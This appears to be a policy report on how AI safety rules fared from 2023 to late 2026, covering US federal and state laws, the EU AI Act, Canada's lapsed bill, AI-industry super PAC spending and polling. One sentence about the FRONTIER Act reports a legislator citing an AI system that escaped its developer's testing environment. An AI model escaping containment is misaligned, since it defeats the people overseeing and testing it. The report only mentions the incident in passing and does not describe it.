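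A Democratic president in 2029 would be a better test of whether these policies last. After the 2026 midterms, Liberal TR Haber's *Tokenization and stablecoins may weather Democrats' sweep* (2026) reported that experts already doubted how long the SEC's and CFTC's new rules would last. A new SEC could withdraw this administration's guidance in days and begin to replace its rules. Democrats would probably need 60 Senate votes to undo the GENIUS Act, which 68 senators voted for.

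## AI rules from 2023 to 2026

Rules for the most capable AI models are much newer than those for nuclear reactors or GM crops. The first American ones date from 2023, and governments have already revoked, delayed or replaced several AI rules.

Most American rules cover models based on how many arithmetic operations a company uses to train them. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, probably took about a fifth of that, so at first no model on the market reached the threshold.

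### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its strictest part relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of its safety tests and how it protected the model's weights. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The order also gave federal agencies well over a hundred other tasks, such as writing guidance on labeling AI-generated content and on discrimination by automated systems.

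The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Other critics objected to using an emergency production law to supervise software. Some also said the order would protect established companies from competition. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, said Biden officials had told him they expected two or three big companies to run the field under close government supervision. Nobody can check his account of these private meetings. The reporting duty would have amounted to only a few emails a year.

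President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. Three days later, he told agencies to find and undo anything they had done under it that hindered AI development.

Parts of Biden's AI policy survived the revocation of his executive order. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's rules on federal agencies' own use of AI, but kept several precautions for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment. The order's training threshold also survived. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the high thresholds in many American bills to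 the order. Revoking the order could not change the state laws that had borrowed from it.

### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
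| Size test for the heaviest duties | None beyond training cost | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Write, follow and publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
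| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalties | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most on liability. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that fell short. A company that had spent $1 billion on computation for a model could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first violation that caused harm and $300 million for later ones. SB 53 has no general duty of care. A company can violate it by failing to publish a safety plan, not following the plan or misleading the state about risks, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

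The two bills also treat small developers differently. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a start-up with $40 million in revenue that spent $150 million of its investors' money training a model above the compute threshold. SB 53 requires the same start-up to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but not to publish a safety plan.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as did venture capital firms and several Democratic members of Congress. They argued that it would drive development out of the state and that start-ups and developers of open-weight models could not take on the liability. After getting amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The opposition from most of the large AI companies is some evidence against the claim that the bill favored incumbents.

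Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He thought a rule based on model size could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how and where a model would be used. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, describes his concern as the bill being too broad and not properly based on risk. Because of the veto, SB 1047 counts as blocked before enactment.

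State legislators responded to the fight by focusing more on transparency and less on liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this shift when it compared the next three important bills, from California, New York and Michigan. California's legislature made SB 53 milder still by dropping a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

This didn't end the opposition. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the result of a years-long lobbying battle and says the law immediately became a top target in Washington. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a constitutional case against bills like it in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. Courts have long held that a state may not excessively burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the California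 and New York proposals risked doing so, because their costs to the whole country far outweighed their local benefits. They would leave the national AI market to Congress and let states police harmful uses within their borders. Their argument is weakest in how it weighs costs and benefits, because publishing a safety plan that a large company has already written costs little, and nobody knows what preventing a catastrophe is worth to California.

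SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and counts as kept. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the law as a way to regulate while still gathering evidence. The law lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose enough for the state to check their claims, and the evidence can inform later laws. The paper also lists what California has yet to settle, including how detailed the safety plans must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Its judgment of the law is favorable, but one contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the state report that recommended this approach and has since joined Anthropic.

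### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She first proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's law, and signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to narrow it.

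The final law drops the ban on release and cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million. It uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million instead of a test based on training costs. New York still goes further than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the largest must keep the state informed about who owns them. The law takes effect in January 2027. It counts as "kept" on the scale because the bargaining took place before there was a rule to weaken, but the scale doesn't show how much the bill lost before it became law.

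Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in spring 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors, a duty that California had dropped. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the bill otherwise follows the same pattern, with New York's 72-hour deadline and $3 million maximum fine. Illinois does not license the auditors, though, so the quality of the audits depends heavily on whom the companies choose. Virginia considered a licensing system the same year but passed a law ordering a study instead.

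By October, all three state laws had been enacted. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute usually favors light regulation, so transparency laws have some support beyond SB 1047's supporters.

### Washington's campaign against state laws

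Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws in 2025. In May, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year freeze on enforcing most state laws that limited or regulated AI models and automated decision systems. Laws that made AI easier to deploy were exempt. Supporters of the freeze said that start-ups could not comply with 50 sets of rules. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, as did child safety groups. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the freeze would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

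Senate Republicans tried to save the freeze by cutting it to five years. The compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because many senators who had been willing to accept a freeze voted to remove it once they saw it would fail. Even so, the vote kept every existing state law in place.

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the order's effect depended on winning lawsuits or on states giving in.

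In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states by statute from regulating the development of AI, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and would still control where data centers are built and how state governments use AI. SB 53 and similar state laws regulate developers, so the proposal would block them.

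### Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess the systems' effects every year, tell people when a system was helping to decide about them, and offer an appeal after an unfavorable decision. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties.

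Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Start-ups and investors said small companies could not afford the assessments, which consumer and labor groups defended. Legislators could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they postponed the law to June 30, 2026.

Trump's December order singled out Colorado's law, claiming it might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department then joined the case, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. The department objected that the law allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity.

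In May 2026, weeks before the deadline and before a court had ruled on the merits, Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people when an automated system plays a part in an important decision, explain unfavorable outcomes, and give people a way to get a human review. The 2024 law counts as weakened, although its original duties never took effect.

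The lawsuit probably mattered less than its timing suggests. A working group convened by the governor had published a similar replacement in March, before xAI sued, and the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the law. Federal pressure may have made it harder for the law's defenders to insist on a stricter replacement.

### The order Trump canceled, and the one he signed

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 raised concerns in the White House about frontier models and led officials to consider reviewing them before release. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 with technology executives in attendance, but he called off the signing that day, telling reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and from technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back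 Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

On June 2 Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the two texts and found that the only substantive difference was that the government would get up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of 90. The objectors had won this concession on a program that was voluntary in both versions. The signed order expressly rejects any mandatory license or approval.

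The order gave Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to devise a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the score above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as banks or utilities, get it. Treasury also runs a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws that AI models find.

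| Biden's 2023 order | After June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers had to report training runs and safety tests | Not restored |
| Voluntary agreements let the government test models | Continued at CAISI; extended to more agencies for cyber risks |
| Published threshold based on training computation | Classified threshold based on cyber skills |
| Guidance on discrimination, consumers and workers | Not restored |

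Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). He is partly right. The government resumed looking at models before release, but it did not recover the power to demand information from unwilling developers. The order also changed little in practice. As CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Because participation is optional, the June order is not a safety rule and is not rated on the outcome scale, so Biden's order remains classified as "reversed".

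#### Why some executives came to want formal rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all praised the June order, which set up a voluntary program. Within two weeks, the government went well beyond it by temporarily banning Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's latest model, steps the order did not mention.

Juan Londono of the Cato Institute had already told O'Brien that he liked the order's voluntary approach, but warned that leaving so much to the head of the NSA could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Davis Wright Tremaine had also asked whether officials would use the review period to extract concessions, and noted that because the threshold was secret, they could widen or narrow the program without telling anyone.

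A statute can suit a company better even when it is more restrictive. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, the Commerce Department could halt the release or even the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The department would have to give its reasons in writing and say what the developer must do to get the order lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the department made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal power could be used to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Unlike in June 2026, a developer would know who could halt its work, for how long, and how to appeal.

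Companies would want predictable treatment even if they had no competitors to shut out. This motive is little evidence of how strict a rule they would accept, because an executive who wants predictability would be happiest with a predictable rule that requires very little.

### Bills before Congress

Several groups in Congress were working on frontier AI bills in late 2026. The bills would impose similar safety duties and differ most on state laws.

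Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first serious bipartisan proposal in June. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, took most of its safety duties from the state laws and added licensed outside verifiers, who would assess large developers every six months. In exchange, it would have overridden for three years any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. According to Trahan's office, it would also have overridden a California law that makes companies summarize their training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass the draft without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

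According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, California would have gained audits under the draft. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in New York and Illinois would have become 15 days, except where someone's life was in imminent danger. The draft also exempted developers with revenue below $50 million, so the imaginary start-up from the California example would not have had to report to anyone.

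#### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The duties rise with the size of the company, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Size test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
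| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The law covers the start-up again, but only in its lowest tier. The sponsors stressed this. Scott Franklin, a Republican, said the bill focuses on a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also quotes Erin Houchin, another Republican, who pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

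A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Department, which could then issue one of the emergency orders described above. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A new Commerce official could raise the size thresholds by rule. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower them, which could become a problem if companies learn to train dangerous models with less computation.

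The FRONTIER Act narrows the override of state laws to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover these subjects, and the summary names all three measures as targets. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

The revision won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The collection is not a cross-section of opinion, but even these supporters had complaints. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That concern is reasonable,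 because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If the override took effect at once, developers could have no state duties for many months while the federal ones were still incomplete.

#### Other proposals

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. The article relies on a Reuters report with anonymous sources, and the senators had not yet published any text. If the account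 is right, a Republican-led negotiation had revived something like the duty of care that helped defeat SB 1047. The senators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts.

On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a rival House bill, the SAFE AI Act. It too would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. But states could set stricter rules, and Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said she wanted to leave room for her state's safeguards, so support for state power does not split neatly along party lines.

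| Proposal | What would happen to state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Budget bill (2025) | Ten-year freeze on most of them |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Three-year override of laws on model development |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Override of frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Override; details unpublished |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | States may go further |

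None of these bills had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any that do not pass by January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would be hard to say whether SB 53 had lasted. California's requirements would no longer have force, but this would not count as a reversal, because developers would owe the federal government most of the same duties and some new ones. The 2025 freeze, had it passed, would have counted as a reversal of every state law it covered.

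### Delay in Europe and a lapsed bill in Canada

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behavior. Systems that help make decisions about jobs, credit, education or policing are "high-risk", and their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. The same rules apply to AI used as a safety component in products such as machines and medical devices. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, are subject to separate duties.

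The high-risk duties drew most of the criticism. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, saying that overlapping and unclear rules were hurting European companies of every size. The group included both small and large firms, among them Mistral, an AI developer challenging the American leaders, and Airbus, an established user of AI. The European Commission also had a practical problem because the technical standards for compliance were late.

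In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those duties would have begun to apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026), duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit moved by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to August 2, 2028. The high-risk rules therefore rate as weakened on the outcome scale.

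The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and respect copyright. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, its developer must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for violations since August 2026. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, saying that the code went beyond the law. The amendment also kept the existing bans and added one on AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

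So the parts of the AI Act closest to SB 53 did not change. One likely reason is that they affect only a few companies, most of them American, while nearly every large European employer or bank may use a high-risk system. Another possible reason is that the general-purpose duties already applied when the Commission proposed the delay, and postponing a duty is easier before companies have started to comply.

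Canada proposed an AI law but never passed it. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later. Civil society groups said that the government had written it without consulting the people it would affect, and that the minister responsible for promoting the industry would also enforce the law. Businesses complained that they could not tell what it would require. The minister offered long amendments, which satisfied few critics. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. It counts as blocked before enactment, although the immediate cause was a political crisis unrelated to AI.

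### Outcomes by December 2026

| Measure | Who attacked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Republicans, some technology investors | Reversed |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Most large developers, investors, start-ups | Blocked before enactment |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Investors, the White House | Kept |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Technology companies, investors | Kept; applies from January 2027 |
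| Colorado AI law (2024) | Start-ups, investors, xAI, the White House | Weakened |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | The White House, through its general campaign | Kept |
| EU high-risk duties (2024) | Large and small European companies | Weakened |
| EU duties for general-purpose models (2024) | Meta and other companies | Kept |
| Canada's AI bill (2022) | Civil society groups, businesses | Blocked before enactment |

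Only the reversal of Biden's order followed a change of government. Democrats held Colorado's governorship and legislature when the state passed, delayed and replaced its law. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed postponing parts of it. In both places, the people who made a rule lost confidence in it before it applied, a different danger from the one that nuclear policy and the SEC's crypto policy faced.

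The rules counted as kept have barely been tested. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures, so none of their laws has faced a hostile state government. The threat has come from Washington, where opponents have held the White House since before any of the three laws passed. So far, those opponents have suffered one lopsided defeat in the Senate and produced a series of drafts.

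## Whether voters or industry money drive the reversals

A government may undo a safety rule because voters dislike it, or because a few companies strongly oppose it while most voters approve of it or have never heard of it. Popularity should protect a rule fairly well if voters drive reversals, but it offers little protection if companies do, because few people change their vote over a testing requirement.

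The US elections of 2024 and 2026 offer a partial test, because technology companies and investors spent heavily to elect allies and pollsters asked voters about some of the same issues. Most of the money went through super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

### Fairshake's two elections

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, got most of its money from the exchange Coinbase, the token company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, mostly on ads that never mentioned crypto. They spent the most, $40 million, to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto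 and AI lost the midterms*).

Fairshake also claimed that 91 percent of its candidates had won in 2024. White argues that it inflates such figures by giving modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. Her count for 2026 supports this. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Their overall win rate was again 91 percent, but in competitive races it was 56 percent. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went toward candidates who lost.

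Ohio is the most useful comparison because Brown ran again in 2026, for the state's other Senate seat. The crypto industry spent $64 million against him, more than in 2024, and he won, though against a different Republican. The obvious difference is the national mood. In 2024 Trump carried Ohio by 11 points and Brown lost by fewer than four, so he may well have lost even without Fairshake's spending.

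Fairshake may still have influenced Congress without deciding many elections. White attributes much of its leverage to lawmakers' fear of it, and a senator who believed that crypto money had beaten Brown had a reason to be careful, even if the belief was false. The reversal of crypto rules after 2024 is consistent with this, but most of it came from agencies under a new president and did not depend on senators fearing Fairshake.

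### Leading the Future

AI investors copied this approach. Their fund, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate voted 99–1 against freezing state AI laws. It supported light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the fund and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations by April 2026.

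Leading the Future's biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, while the rival network Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore did not gain a vote against safety laws by defeating Bores, though his loss might still discourage other state legislators from writing them.

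After that the fund faltered. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it received no new donations between July and September, and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. It even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. In the general election it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. By Gage's count, it entered three competitive races and lost all three. Of these, it spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, with $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won.

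### Public First and the other pro-safety funds

The industry did not spend as a bloc. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million that could be used on elections.

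Public First backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and is now going to Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two newer funds, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Gage credits them with 11 defeats in 11 attempts, but that counts Ohio's Jon Husted twice because he is on both funds' lists. They defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans.

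Democrats took both houses of Congress that night, flipping more than 40 House seats, and party explains these results better than AI policy does. In one Florida House race, the industry group Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety group Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won in the same Democratic wave that defeated the industry's candidates elsewhere.

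#### Reconciling the totals

Published figures for AI money in these elections run from about $50 million to $140 million. They differ mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Before the general election | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates by all AI-focused super PACs | November 6 | Gage |
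| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker | November 5 | Stan |
| Over $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised | April | Axios |

The side that wanted stricter rules spent more. Of Gage's $72.3 million, $44.4 million came from the pro-safety funds and $27.9 million from the industry side. The $79 million figure is larger although it is a day older, presumably because the two trackers classify some groups differently. Dates don't explain another small mismatch either. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million in mid-October, which is more than Gage gives for the whole industry side three weeks later.

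The gap between what Leading the Future raised and what it spent on candidates is much bigger. It raised $140 million, spent $28 million and had about $20 million left in the bank, so over $90 million is unaccounted for. Some of that belonged to nonprofit advocacy groups, which NOTUS (2026) says the network included in an earlier fundraising total. Some presumably paid for staff and consultants. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group has complained that this hides who received the money. None of these totals includes ordinary lobbying, so they understate what the industry spends to influence rules.

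### Winning elections with an AI company's money

Anthropic's money helps safety advocates compete with Leading the Future, but it also gives their opponents an example of an established company paying for the rules it wants. After the election, Public First's Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." The remark helped David Sacks's case, since he had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for a year. The researcher Molly White told NPR that the contest between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

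Her description damages both sides, though. Leading the Future's donors argue that regulation entrenches incumbents, yet one of the largest donors was the president of OpenAI, itself a leading incumbent. Because large firms were paying for both campaigns, the text of a law is better evidence of whether it protects them than the source of the money. SB 53 goes easier on smaller developers, which makes it a poor way to shield Anthropic from start-ups.

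Voters may object to AI money whichever side it comes from. Data for Progress polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed them. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes that the poll was commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, a fund whose stated goal is to make AI money "politically toxic", so it had reason to want this result. But if the result is even roughly right, it applies to Public First's candidates too. Public First's affiliates seem to have recognized the risk, since neither Jobs and Democracy PAC nor Defending Our Values PAC mentions AI in its name. The Texas Tribune (2026) also found AI-linked funds running ads that did not mention the technology.

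Guardrails Alliance takes money from teachers' unions, which makes it harder to dismiss as an AI company's project, but it also takes money from AI company employees.

### What people want from AI rules

Polls show no sign that the public has turned against AI safety rules. McGuire reports in *The Coming AI Backlash* that 26 percent of American voters have positive feelings about AI and 46 percent negative, and that only 10 percent of Americans are more excited than concerned. These results are weak evidence of support for particular rules, since a person can dislike AI and also distrust regulators.

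Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education. One question was "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was well above the midpoint in every country, and the United States was among the three most favorable. People tend to agree with statements that sound responsible, so this question alone would be weak evidence.

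The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, a method designed to force trade-offs. Each person saw two imaginary regulatory proposals side by side and picked one. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- whether they put safety or innovation first
- whether governments or technology companies would be in charge
- whether the rules would be national or international

One pair might include a safety-first plan run by companies and an innovation-first plan run by governments. The researchers mixed the features at random, so they could isolate each feature's effect by averaging over thousands of choices, even though no single choice shows why someone preferred a plan.

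People chose safety-first proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first ones about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference for safety, because in many pairs both proposals had the same goal and people had to choose on other grounds. Where the goals differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 60 percent of the time. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans preferred government control to company control and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

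Political ideology made no difference to these preferences, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a rule to outlast a change of government. But the experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, not the testing of frontier models, and its hypothetical proposals had no price. It also could not measure how much respondents cared, and someone who picked the safety plan may never think about it again.

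### How much AI mattered in November

An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The difference between these findings depends largely on the question asked.

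| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | How big a factor were AI data centers in your vote? | 56% crucial or major |
| NBC poll, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

The questions are paraphrased. A voter can call five issues "major" but name only one as the most important, and for most people that was something other than AI, such as the cost of living. The 1 percent figure comes from the founder of Cygnal, a Republican firm, who gave it at an event described by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. NBC's October result points the same way, so the figure isn't just partisan spin.

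The better evidence for Hashim's view is how people voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data center built in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) disagrees with Hashim but concedes that Democrats whose ads featured data centers tended to do worse than those whose ads didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, leaving Democrats little to gain from the issue. That may be right, but it would also mean that the issue changed politicians' positions more than it shifted votes between parties.

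The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. With Trump unpopular on almost every issue, nobody can tell how much that anxiety contributed.

### Anger at data centers and support for safety rules

Voters opposed data center development on 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

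The backlash against data centers is mainly about electricity bills, water and the local environment. Frontier safety rules such as SB 53 address none of these concerns. Nor does a town's ban on a data center make any company test its models, and the company can build in the next county. A politician could satisfy these voters by blocking construction and still vote to repeal AI safety laws.

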